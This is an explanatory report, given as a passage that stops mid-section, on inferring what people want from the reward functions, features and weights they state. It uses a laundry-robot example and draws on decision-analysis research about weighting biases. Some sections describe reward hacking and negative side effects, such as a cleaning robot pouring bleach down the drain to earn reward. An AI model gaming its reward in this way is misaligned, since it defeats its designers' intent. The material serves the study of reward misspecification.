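# Learning what people want from the features and reward functions they state

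## What a reward function is and what people can be asked about it

A reward function is a formula that scores an artificial agent's behaviour, with high numbers for what its designer wants and low numbers for what the designer does not want. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, the agent searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Somebody has to supply the formula, which is hard for most tasks outside games. A system can try to work it out from what people do. It can also ask them which aspects of a situation matter, how much each one counts, or what formula they would write.

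### States, features and weights

A household robot might carry laundry from the washing machine to a hamper in the bedroom. The *state* of the home at any moment is where the robot stands, what it holds, and where the furniture is. When the robot takes an *action*, such as one step to the left, the home passes into a new state. Researchers usually describe such a problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps available. Some versions replace the horizon with a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *trajectory*, written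 ξ, is a sequence of states and actions, here one route through the home.

A *feature* is a measurable property of a situation or a trajectory. Three will do for the laundry: whether it reaches the hamper (1 or 0), the number of steps, and the number of those steps on the living-room rug. A *weight* is the number that says how much a feature counts for or against. Suppose the weights are +20, −1 and −2. Writing φ for the list of feature values and w for the list of weights, the reward is

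r(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = 20 × delivered − 1 × steps − 2 × rug steps

| Route | Delivered | Steps | Rug steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 1 | 6 | 4 | 20 − 6 − 8 = 6 |
| Round the rug | 1 | 9 | 0 | 20 − 9 − 0 = 11 |

The robot goes around the rug. If the rug weight were −0.5, the direct route would score 12 and the robot would go straight across. Its choice changes at a weight of −0.75. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change how the routes rank in either case, so only the ratios between the weights a person states affect the ranking.

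This is a *linear* reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) used it for tasks such as driving, where it may be difficult to write down exactly how to trade one aim against another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) also used it, and points out that its main weakness is that it is only as good as its features. If the robot's only features were the red, green and blue values of the floor, probably no set of weights would express "keep off the rug".

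### What a slightly wrong reward can do

The *true reward* is the reward function that would capture what the person wants. The system never sees it, and instead gets a *proxy reward*, the function that a person (the *designer*) writes down or selects. The idea of a true reward is a simplification, though it seems a fair one for laundry. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that no true reward may exist where the result is a matter of taste and people's judgements are inconsistent.

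Designers seldom get the proxy right on the first try. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a loop in which designers evaluate a reward function, adjust it, and repeat until the behaviour looks acceptable. The proxy therefore tends to fit the *training environment*, the situation the designer had in mind or tested. Problems arise in a *test environment*, a new situation in which the system must later act.

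Suppose the designer tuned the three weights in a home without ornaments, and someone then puts a vase on the path round the rug. Breaking the vase subtracts 50 from the true reward. The usual route still scores 11 on the proxy, while a wider detour of 11 steps that spares the vase scores 9, so the robot takes the usual route and gets a true reward of 11 − 50 = −39. The proxy has no weight for vases, and in a linear reward this has the same effect as a weight of zero, even though the designer never said that vases do not matter.

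*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this a *negative side effect*. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption there for a tiny gain on its task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the agent could still short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list everything it might damage.

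*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a model world with limited resources, in which a person values several attributes but the robot optimises a proxy that mentions only some of them. If the robot's optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could still give up a little of that attribute and spend the freed resources on one the proxy mentions. True utility also falls below any given level if the unmentioned attributes can fall far enough and no attribute can go to infinity while true utility stays above a fixed level.

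One example is a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. As the recommender optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. It also ends up falling if the proxy contains any other pair of the attributes. The result depends on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources, so it doesn't apply to something like a vase that isn't in the way.

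The second kind of failure can happen without such an omission. Features are measurements, so the robot has to detect delivery from sensor readings. Suppose a camera recognises the shape of the hamper and a receiver picks up a radio tag sewn into it. In the training home the two always agree, so the designer could put the 20 points on either one, or split them evenly, and the robot would take the same routes. She puts all 20 on the camera. In the next home, a dog basket of the same shape stands three steps from the washing machine. The proxy gives 20 − 3 = 17 for dropping the laundry in the dog basket and 11 for taking it to the bedroom. The true reward is −3 for the basket and 11 for the bedroom.

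In *reward hacking*, an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent. Amodei and colleagues imagine, for example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded according to how much bleach it uses. Bleach use ordinarily goes along with clean offices, but under strong optimisation the robot might pour the bleach down the drain.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for whether a proxy reward is hackable. It is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Suppose an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are each worth 1 when clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (true value 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). Roughly,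 omissions are harmless if their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing the proxy includes.

The test is very strict, though. If the agent can use any randomised policy, a proxy for a non-trivial true reward passes only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes a threshold that better matches what a robot's owner would complain about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable when maximising it brings less true reward than the reference policy did.

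Testing may not reveal the problem in time. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which optimising a proxy reward also raised the true reward for a while, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising.

### What a person can state

The robot's designer, or any other member of the household, could answer several kinds of question:

- For a weight: "How many extra steps is it worth to avoid one step on the rug?"
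- For the feature that decided a preference: "You chose the way round. Was that because of the rug or because of the number of steps?"
- For a feature the robot lacks, such as closeness to fragile things, which the person would have to teach it to measure.
- For a whole reward function: all the features, with a number on each.
- For a description in words, such as "keep off the rug when the washing is wet".

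Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers on human feedback, distinguish feedback on instances ("this route was bad") from feedback on features ("rugs should be avoided"). They add a third level, facts about the person that affect how far to trust the answers, such as poor eyesight that makes small objects hard to tell apart. In practice the levels are not always separate, since people speaking freely can mix all three. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) handles this by identifying which features an utterance refers to.

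Most systems instead ask people for demonstrations or comparisons, which don't require them to explain what they want. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the system infers a reward function under which that behaviour would be good. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In a plain comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks one, which gives the system little information. If the owner picks the route round the rug, and the step weight is known to be −1, the system learns that the rug weight is below −0.75, provided that the rug was the reason for the choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that, with linear rewards, each comparison divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. A demonstration rules out more, because the person chose one route over every other possible route, but it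 teaches the system nothing about vases if the home has none. A statement about features can cover situations that nobody has seen yet. However, people must know what they want in terms the robot can measure, and when they write a whole reward function they must also foresee what the robot will do with it.

### Learning from an answer

Suppose the robot's software allows for two possible true rewards. Under one the rug weight is −2 (the owner minds the rug), and under the other it is −0.5 (the owner hardly minds). Before any question each has a probability of 0.5; these starting probabilities are the *prior*. The robot asks which way to go, and the owner answers "round". Say that owners who mind the rug give this answer nine times in ten, and owners who hardly mind give it three times in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis,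 then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(minds | "round") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The new probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, are the *posterior*, and they serve as the prior for the next answer. A second such answer would raise 0.75 to 0.9 if the two answers are independent given the true reward. Answers from the same person to the same question, asked twice in a row, are unlikely to be independent in this sense.

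The figures of nine and three in ten were invented. A working system needs an *observation model*, a formula for how probable each answer is under each possible true reward. The usual one is

P(answer) ∝ exp(β × value)

where the value of an answer is the true reward of what it leads to. To get probabilities, one computes the exponential for every available answer and divides each by the sum. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*, which says how reliably the person gives the best answer. For an owner who hardly minds the rug, going across is worth 12 and going round 11. At β = 1 the chance of the better answer, "across", is e¹² / (e¹² + e¹¹), or about 0.73. For an owner who minds, the values are 6 and 11.

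| β | Owner who hardly minds says "across" | Owner who minds says "round" | Posterior for "minds" after "round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.993 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.993 | nearly 1 | 0.993 |

At β = 0 people answer at random and the software learns nothing. As β grows without limit, an answer becomes a hard constraint that rules out every reward function under which it was not the best. The last column also shows that if the owner really answers at β = 1 and the software assumes 5, one answer makes it 99% confident when the evidence supports only 79%. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying all weights by ten changes the predicted answers exactly as multiplying β by ten would.

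Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. They also extend it to answers that are not trajectories. A sentence or a written reward function earns no reward itself, so they assign it the reward of the behaviour it would produce.

The formula treats all mistakes as random, with minor ones common and serious ones rare. It does not account for habitual mistakes, such as a designer forgetting about vases every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors of this kind among the things their simple model does not cover.

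### Regret, and the choice between obeying and inferring

*Regret* is the true reward of the best available trajectory minus the true reward of the trajectory the system chose using the learned reward. When outcomes are uncertain, regret is the difference in expected true reward. With the vase in the way, the wide detour had a true reward of 9 and the robot's route had −39, so the regret was 48. With the dog basket, the regret was 11 − (−3) = 14. In the training home, both proxies had a regret of zero. Wrong weights do not always cause regret. For example, with a rug weight of −1 instead of −2, the robot still goes round the rug.

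When a person states a reward function, should a system follow it literally or treat it as evidence of what the person wants? A robot that follows the written reward to the letter incurs the 48, but it is easy to predict, and its designer keeps control over what it pursues. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a system should instead treat the written reward as evidence. Weights tuned in a home without ornaments would then be decent evidence about rugs but almost none about vases. This inference needs a model of how people err, and Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model the robot may infer a worse reward function than the designer could have written by hand.

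## Asking for feature weights and reward values

Most of the evidence on how well people can say how much each feature counts comes from decision analysis, a field that helps people choose between options that are better in some ways and worse in others, such as apartments or sites for a power plant. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is a standard reference. Decision analysts use "attribute" for what this report calls a "feature".

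### The additive utility function

An analyst scores each option on each feature, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The analyst then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here uᵢ(xᵢ) is the score on feature i, and the weights k add up to one. The laundry robot's linear reward is the case where every uᵢ is a straight line. The two kinds of weight have different units, though, because the robot's weight of −2 applies to one step on the rug and k applies to the whole range from the worst level to the best.

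Adding up scores makes sense only if the features don't interact in the person's preferences. The usual condition is *mutual preferential independence*, which means that how a person trades some features against each other does not depend on the levels of the remaining features. With three or more features, this is enough for an additive function (Dyer and Smith, *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, 2022). An owner's preferences violate this condition if she minds the robot crossing the rug only when the washing is wet, because the number of extra steps she would accept to keep the robot off the rug depends on whether the washing is wet. The analyst can often fix this by choosing another feature, in this case "rug steps with wet washing".

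When outcomes are uncertain, an additive utility needs a stronger condition, *additive independence*. The lecture notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* state it with two lotteries. For example, one lottery could give an even chance of a short route over the rug or a long route off it, and the other an even chance of a short route off the rug or a long route over it. Both lotteries give the same chance of a long route and the same chance of crossing the rug, so an owner with an additive utility would be indifferent between them. If she prefers the first because it avoids the chance of a long route that also dirties the rug, no set of additive weights describes her preferences.

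### Swing weighting

In *swing weighting*, the analyst asks about changing a feature from its worst value to its best, rather than how "important" the feature is. Suppose a lodger moves in with the owner of the laundry robot, and the robot has to learn the lodger's weights too. The routes under consideration range from 16 steps (worst) to 6 (best), and from 4 rug steps (worst) to 0 (best).

1. The lodger imagines the worst case on every feature: no delivery, 16 steps, 4 of them on the rug.
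2. She says which single feature she would move to its best level first. She picks delivery, and that swing gets 100 points.
3. She compares the other swings with this one. Going from 16 steps to 6 is worth half as much to her (50 points), and going from 4 rug steps to none is worth a quarter (25).
4. The analyst divides each score by the total, 175.

| Feature | Worst to best | Swing score | Weight k | Reward per unit |
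|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 0 to 1 | 100 | 0.57 | +20 |
| Steps | 16 to 6 | 50 | 0.29 | −1 |
| Rug steps | 4 to 0 | 25 | 0.14 | −1.25 |

The last column shows her answers converted into a reward function for the robot. Delivery is again set at 20, so every 5 points equal 1 unit of reward. The rug swing is therefore worth 5 units, or 1.25 for each of the four steps. The lodger minds the rug less than the owner does, but the robot still goes round it, because that route scores 11 and the direct route scores 20 − 6 − 5 = 9.

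### What happens when the range changes

Because k applies to a whole range, it has to change when the range does. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, explain this with apartments. Suppose someone values a $20 cut in rent exactly as much as living 10 miles closer to work. If the rent cut is worth 10 points on a 100-point rent scale and the 10 miles are worth 50 points on a 100-point distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If all the apartments lay between 5 and 15 miles from work, those same 10 miles would be worth the full 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight, even though the person's preferences hadn't changed.

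Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people adjust their weights when a feature's range changes. They had 24 psychology students evaluate five apartments and five sites for a natural gas plant, each described by six features. The students gave weights, then gave them again after the range of one feature had grown or shrunk (for the apartments, the number of break-ins). The instructions told them to take ranges into account. Four students could not follow the procedure, and the other twenty did not adjust their weights appropriately. In a second experiment, participants chose between cars described by only two features. When the experimenters doubled one range and asked outright whether the weights should change, most participants said no.

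In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested two ways of obtaining weights. With both, people adjusted their weights to the attribute ranges, but less than the theory requires. The researchers measured this with a range sensitivity index, which is 0 if people leave the weight alone and 1 if they adjust it fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

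How much harm this does depends on how close the routes' scores are. Suppose the robot's software now allows for routes with up to 8 rug steps. The lodger feels the same about each step, so the rug swing should get 50 points. If she repeats her old answer of 25, the software spreads 5 units of reward over 8 steps and learns a rug weight of −0.625. The direct route then scores 20 − 6 − 2.5 = 11.5, against 11 for going round, so the robot crosses the rug. With an index of 0.34, she would answer 33.5, the rug weight would be about −0.84, and the direct route would score 10.65, so the robot would still go round. It crosses the rug only when the index is below 0.2.

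The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 when people made direct trade-offs, adjusting one feature until it balanced another. In one problem, the features were a starting salary of $25,000 to $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of vacation. People who rated importance directly gave vacation no more weight when its range doubled.

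Monat argues that analysts should stop asking people to adjust their weights to the range of the options. People seem to have their own sense of what a terrible or excellent price is, so the analyst can use those two prices as the ends of the scale and combine it with ordinary importance ratings. He tried this with 42 students and staff choosing among three cars priced within $200 of one another. One car, the Accord, was clearly better on everything except price. Everyone's ratings on these wider scales put it first, and so did the swing weights of 41 of the 42. The swing weights of six people ranked a Cavalier above a Saturn, which cost $100 more but had slightly better mileage and style. Monat counts these rankings as errors, which is probably right for most buyers, though someone could consistently prefer to keep the $100. The weights on price are stronger evidence of a problem, since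 the median swing weight was 0.33 where the two methods disagreed and 0.11 where they agreed. The people whose results disagreed had apparently weighted price in general instead of the $200 difference they were asked about.

People's answers to direct trade-off questions can also fail to scale with the amounts involved. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a survey in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If they would pay $120 and $100, they would be valuing each 1-in-100,000 reduction in risk at $10 in one answer and $25 in the other. Similarly, if a robot asked how many extra steps it should take to avoid one rug step and multiplied the answer by four, it might get a different result than if it asked about four rug steps at once.

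Baron thinks it more promising to show people their inconsistencies and ask them to resolve the conflict. Keeney and Raiffa had argued that this usually works because people feel less sure of some answers than of others and so can revise those. In a 1999 study of health judgements by Baron and colleagues, participants raised no serious objection to such checks, and different measures agreed more often after participants had made each one consistent. A robot could likewise tell the lodger that her two answers imply different rug weights and ask her to resolve the difference.

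### What happens when a feature is split

Suppose the software replaces "rug steps" with "steps on the rug's border" and "steps on the rug's centre". The two new weights should add up to the old 0.14. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, spelled out in three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives spelled out in more detail got significantly more weight. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

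*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the explanation that people start from equal weights and move too little towards their real preferences. A system could build this into its observation model. If the lodger moves exactly halfway towards her real weight of 0.14 for the rug, a single rug feature starts at 0.33 and ends at 0.24. When the rug is split into two features, it starts with half of the total weight and ends at 0.32. Software that knew she moves halfway could work back to 0.14 from either answer.

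Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the earlier conclusions rest on averages over large groups. Averages of weights tend towards equality and may not describe any individual. A further experiment, in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting can raise or lower a feature's weight. One suggested cause is that the numbers people give mostly reflect how they rank the features, and only partly how strongly they feel about each.

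This would explain effects in both directions. For example, someone might always give 100 points to the top feature and halve the score at each rank. With three features, the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If the bottom feature splits in two, its parts get 25 and 12.5 points out of 187.5, and their combined weight rises to 0.20. If the top feature instead splits into two parts that both rank just below the next feature, they get 50 and 25 points, and their combined weight falls from 0.57 to 0.40. Correcting for a fixed upward bias would make this second answer worse by lowering the weight further. The engineer who decides how finely to divide a reward function's features therefore influences the answers people give.

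Splitting possible events also affects people's choices. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, ran an online experiment with real payoffs. When they divided one event into two, the share of people choosing the option that did better in that event rose by about 19.5 percentage points.

### Stated weights and the weights behind choices

Another test of a stated weight is whether it matches what the person does. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed early studies that made this comparison in 1971 and concluded that people overstate their reliance on minor features and understate their reliance on the few that dominate their judgements. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson argued more broadly that people have little access to the processes behind their choices, and that their explanations are mostly inferences made afterwards. If they are right, the weights people state are inferences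 about themselves that an observer could also have made.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found people's reports to be considerably more accurate than this. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each with nine features, and then reported the weight they thought they had put on each feature. The researchers fitted models to the choices and, for each person, correlated the fitted weights with the reported ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report. Without the single-feature users, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. The researchers also described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction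 for the correlation was 0.44.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people were merely inferring their weights from their own behaviour by showing each person's choices to an observer, who was paid to estimate the weights accurately. The original participants' reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films. Observers did no better when they were similar to the person they watched in age, sex or other demographics. These results are good evidence against the strong reading of Nisbett and Wilson, at least for choices like these.

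Morris and colleagues also think the older studies underestimated people because they assumed that everyone adds up weighted features. In their own data, only 40% did. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking at only one feature. Shortcuts also matter for systems that learn rewards from choices, because someone may care about traffic noise yet ignore it when comparing a hundred pairs of homes. A gap between stated and fitted weights therefore doesn't show which is closer to what the person wants.

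The conditions favoured accurate reports, because the experimenters told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose and asked about it right afterwards. Even so, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the personality or ability measures predicted accuracy, so a system could not use them to identify whose stated weights to trust.

Trade-offs inferred from concrete decisions don't stay fixed either. Baron asked 53 people how much they would pay to save travel time when buying a CD player or a television, and how much travel time they would accept to save money. The television prices were three times as high, which should make no difference to the value of an hour. For matching questions, the implied value of an hour was nearly twice as high for the television, for example $29.44 against $15.68.

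### Asking only what the decision needs

An exact weight is often unnecessary. For example, the laundry robot goes round the rug for any rug weight below −0.75. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use this to reduce the burden on the person. Their reward function can have a separate number for every combination of state and action, instead of being limited to a few weighted features. The system starts with only an upper and a lower bound on each number.

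It then asks *bound questions*, such as "Is this reward at least 5?" A yes raises the lower bound to 5, and a no lowers the upper bound to 5. The person never has to produce a number and can answer by choosing between two prospects. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 10, a reward is at least 5 if she likes it at least as much as a coin flip between the worst and the best.

While the rewards are still uncertain, the system needs some way to pick a policy. It can't compute a policy's regret without the true reward, but it can compute the worst case over all reward functions r within the bounds:

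maximum regret(π) = maximum over r of (value of the best policy under r − value of policy π under r)

The system chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which decision theorists call the *minimax regret* policy. If this policy's maximum regret is 4, no other policy can be better by more than 4 in expected value, as long as the true reward lies within the bounds.

Suppose policy A yields a reward of 6, and policy B yields an unknown reward w between 0 and 10. A falls short of B by at most 4, when w is 10, and B falls short of A by at most 6, when w is 0. The system asks, "Is w at least 5?"

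| What the system knows | A's maximum regret | B's maximum regret | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w is between 0 and 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 0 = 6 | A |
| Answer "yes": w is between 5 and 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 5 = 1 | B |
| Answer "no": w is below 5 | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 | A |

So one answer cuts the lowest achievable maximum regret from 4 to either 1 or 0. These figures assume that the system must pick A or B outright. Regan and Boutilier also allow it to randomise. Choosing B with probability 0.4 would lower the initial figure from 4 to 2.4, and choosing B with probability 0.8 after a yes would lower the figure from 1 to 0.8.

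A lot of earlier work used the *maximin* rule, which picks the policy with the best guaranteed outcome. After a yes, B guarantees 5 and A guarantees 6, so maximin still picks A, even though B could be 4 better and is at most 1 worse.

In a larger problem, the system also has to decide which reward to ask about. A simple rule is to ask about the midpoint of the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's preferred rule weights each interval's width by how often the system would encounter that state and action, under either its current policy or the rival policy that causes the maximum regret. If neither route enters the kitchen, the robot has no reason to ask what a step in the kitchen is worth. Their rule still asks about the midpoint, which is not always the best point to ask about. In the example above, asking "Is w at least 6?" would have settled the choice with one answer.

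Finding the minimax regret policy takes a good deal of computation. The program proposes a policy, searches for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret, and adds that function to a list. It then finds a new policy that minimizes the largest regret over the list, and repeats the search. It stops when the search finds no reward function that gives the current policy more regret than those already listed. The exact search is practical only for small problems, but in tests an approximation was off by well under 10% on average.

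Regan and Boutilier tried the method on 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With their preferred rule, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The system had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but needed more to prove that the policy was near-optimal. Most of the uncertainty about the rewards remained when the system had found the best policy. The intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length at the end, against 15.6% with the widest-interval rule, which reduced regret more slowly.

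They also simulated sharing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 state-action combinations. With maximin, the questions covered 68%.

A program, rather than a person, answered these questions by looking up the true reward, so the answers were always correct. This seems reasonable for servers, which can work out the answer with some computation, but a lodger might not put up with a hundred questions about her laundry, and she could misunderstand them. Regan and Boutilier warn that people may confuse the immediate reward of a state with what it leads to. For example, the doorway to the bedroom is good because it leads to the hamper. If the lodger therefore says that standing in the doorway is worth at least 5, the robot may stay there and collect 5 at every step. Their method does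 not deal with this problem, but they suggest that comparisons of whole trajectories, or summaries of them, would help.

### Intervals and probabilities

Intervals also depend on every answer being true. Suppose w is 4 and the person mistakenly says it is at least 5. The system switches to B because it calculates a maximum loss of 1, but the actual loss is 2. If w were 0, the loss would be 6. Later questions will not reveal the mistake, because the system now takes 5 as the minimum and only asks about values between its current bounds.

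Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work and point out that some Bayesian methods already allow them. Such a method assigns a probability to every value of w, and a single fallible answer never reduces any of these probabilities to zero. If all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely at first and people answer correctly nine times in ten, then after "yes, at least 5" there is still a 10% chance that w is below 5. The expected value of B is 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 7, so the system chooses B, as the interval method does. If it then asks whether w is at least 4 and the answer is no, the two answers contradict each other and no interval fits both. The Bayesian system combines them, which lowers the expected value of B to about 5.05, and switches back to A.

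This approach requires someone to supply the starting probabilities and the error rate, and it loses the worst-case guarantee. A constant error rate is also crude, since people presumably make more mistakes when w is close to the number in the question. The exponential formula with β allows for that, and methods based on asking people which feature decided a preference use a similar model for noisy answers.

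Systematic errors are harder to model than random slips. If the lodger gives the rug 25 points whatever the range, or gives it more weight whenever the software lists it in two parts, her answers will agree when the robot asks again. A Bayesian system that treats those answers as independent will become increasingly confident in the wrong weight.

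## Asking which feature decided a preference

A person may know that she disliked a particular drive because the car was near the edge of the road, even if she can't say how much she minds that. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, use this knowledge to teach a reward function to an autonomous car. The person watches two simulated trajectories in the same traffic and picks the one she prefers. She then answers what Basu and colleagues call a feature query by choosing, from a list, the feature most responsible for her preference.

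They looked for an alternative to demonstrations partly because they had earlier found that people want a car to drive more defensively than they do themselves, even though they think they want it to drive like them. Comparisons avoid that problem, but each one has only two possible answers and doesn't show why the person chose one.

### Two answers and two observation models

For the comparison, Basu and colleagues use the usual exponential formula, with the total reward of each trajectory as its value and a rationality coefficient βc. The which-feature question has its own coefficient βf, since people may be better at one kind of answer than the other. Each feature contributes its weight times the absolute difference between the two trajectories on that feature:

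P(names feature f) = exp(βf × contribution of f) / sum over all features i of exp(βf × contribution of i)

The model treats the two answers as independent given the true reward, so the probability of both is the product of these two numbers.

Suppose the software is considering two possible true rewards, with weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two features. Trajectory A is better than B by 1 on the first feature and by 2 on the second. The person says she prefers A because of the second feature. With βc = 2 and βf = 2.5, the model gives:

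| | Weights (0.6, 0.4) | Weights (0.9, 0.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of first feature | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | |
| Contribution of second feature | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | |
| Probability of "A" | 0.943 | 0.900 | 1.05 |
| Probability of "second feature" | 0.622 | 0.148 | 4.2 |

If both candidates start at 50%, the comparison alone raises the first to 51%, and the two answers together raise it to 81%. The comparison is almost useless here because A is better on both features, so anyone with positive weights would probably choose it.

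Comparisons are more useful when the features conflict. Suppose A is still better by 1 on the first feature, but B is better by 2 on the second. If the person chooses B, that choice alone favours the first candidate by 3.0 to 1. This case also shows a problem with the independence assumption. B is better only on the second feature, so a consistent person who prefers B has to name that feature, and her answer adds no information. The model still multiplies the odds by 4.2, to 12.7 to 1, which raises the first candidate's probability from 75% to 93%. Basu and colleagues describe independence as a design choice that allows for someone who gets the comparison wrong but still knows which feature matters. They mention the alternative of counting a feature as a likely answer only if it favours the chosen trajectory.

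The printed formula for the which-feature question also seems to contain a slip. It takes the absolute value of the difference between the trajectories but keeps the sign of the weight, so it makes a person very unlikely to name a feature she strongly dislikes. For example, the owner of the laundry robot has weights of −1 for steps and −2 for rug steps. The two routes differ by 3 steps and 4 rug steps, so the contributions are −3 and −8, while delivery contributes 0 because both routes deliver the laundry. At βf = 1, the printed formula gives a 95% chance that she names delivery and 0.03% that she names the rug. When Basu and colleagues fitted βf to people's answers, they used the absolute value of the whole contribution, which gives the rug 99.3% and is presumably what they meant. The two versions agree if every weight is positive, so a programmer could avoid the problem by defining each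 feature so that more of it is better.

### Choosing which pair to show

The car chooses each pair of trajectories by *volume removed*. Before Bayes' rule rescales the updated probabilities of the candidate rewards, they add up to P(a), the probability that the software had given to answer a beforehand. The missing part, 1 − P(a), is the volume removed, so a surprising answer removes more than an expected one. The car doesn't know which answer it will get, so it takes the expected value:

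expected volume removed = sum over answers of P(a) × (1 − P(a)) = 1 − sum of P(a)²

For the pair in the table, this is 0.14 with the comparison alone and 0.55 with the which-feature question added.

This rule has a serious flaw, because it can give the maximum score to a question even when the software learns nothing from the answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that no question scores higher than one that shows the same trajectory twice. If the options are identical, all K answers are equally likely whatever the person wants, so the score is 1 − 1/K, the maximum.

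The same argument applies when a which-feature question follows a comparison, because two identical trajectories also make the person equally likely to name any feature. With two features there are four possible pairs of answers, so the score is 0.75, well above the 0.55 for the useful question. With seven features the score is 0.93. The rule scores unpredictable answers highly, whether they are unpredictable because the software doesn't know the person's preferences or because the person can't tell the options apart.

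Near-ties have the same problem. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They think volume removal has worked in practice because the search usually stops at some other question before it finds the useless one. They also had people answer 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, which also accounts for how confidently the person can answer. Fifteen people did this for simulated tasks and twelve for a real robot arm. They rated the information-gain questions easier in every task.

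### Simulated drivers and real ones

Basu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing questions from a fixed pool of 7,000, in which every trajectory was the best under some plausible reward function. The reward had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and closeness to the edge of the road. A simulated driver answered up to 40 questions for each of 20 true rewards.

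When the simulated drivers never made mistakes, the which-feature questions helped on all four measures. After the same number of questions, the software gave more probability to the true reward and to rewards close to it, its best guess had weights closer to the true ones, and regret in new environments was lower.

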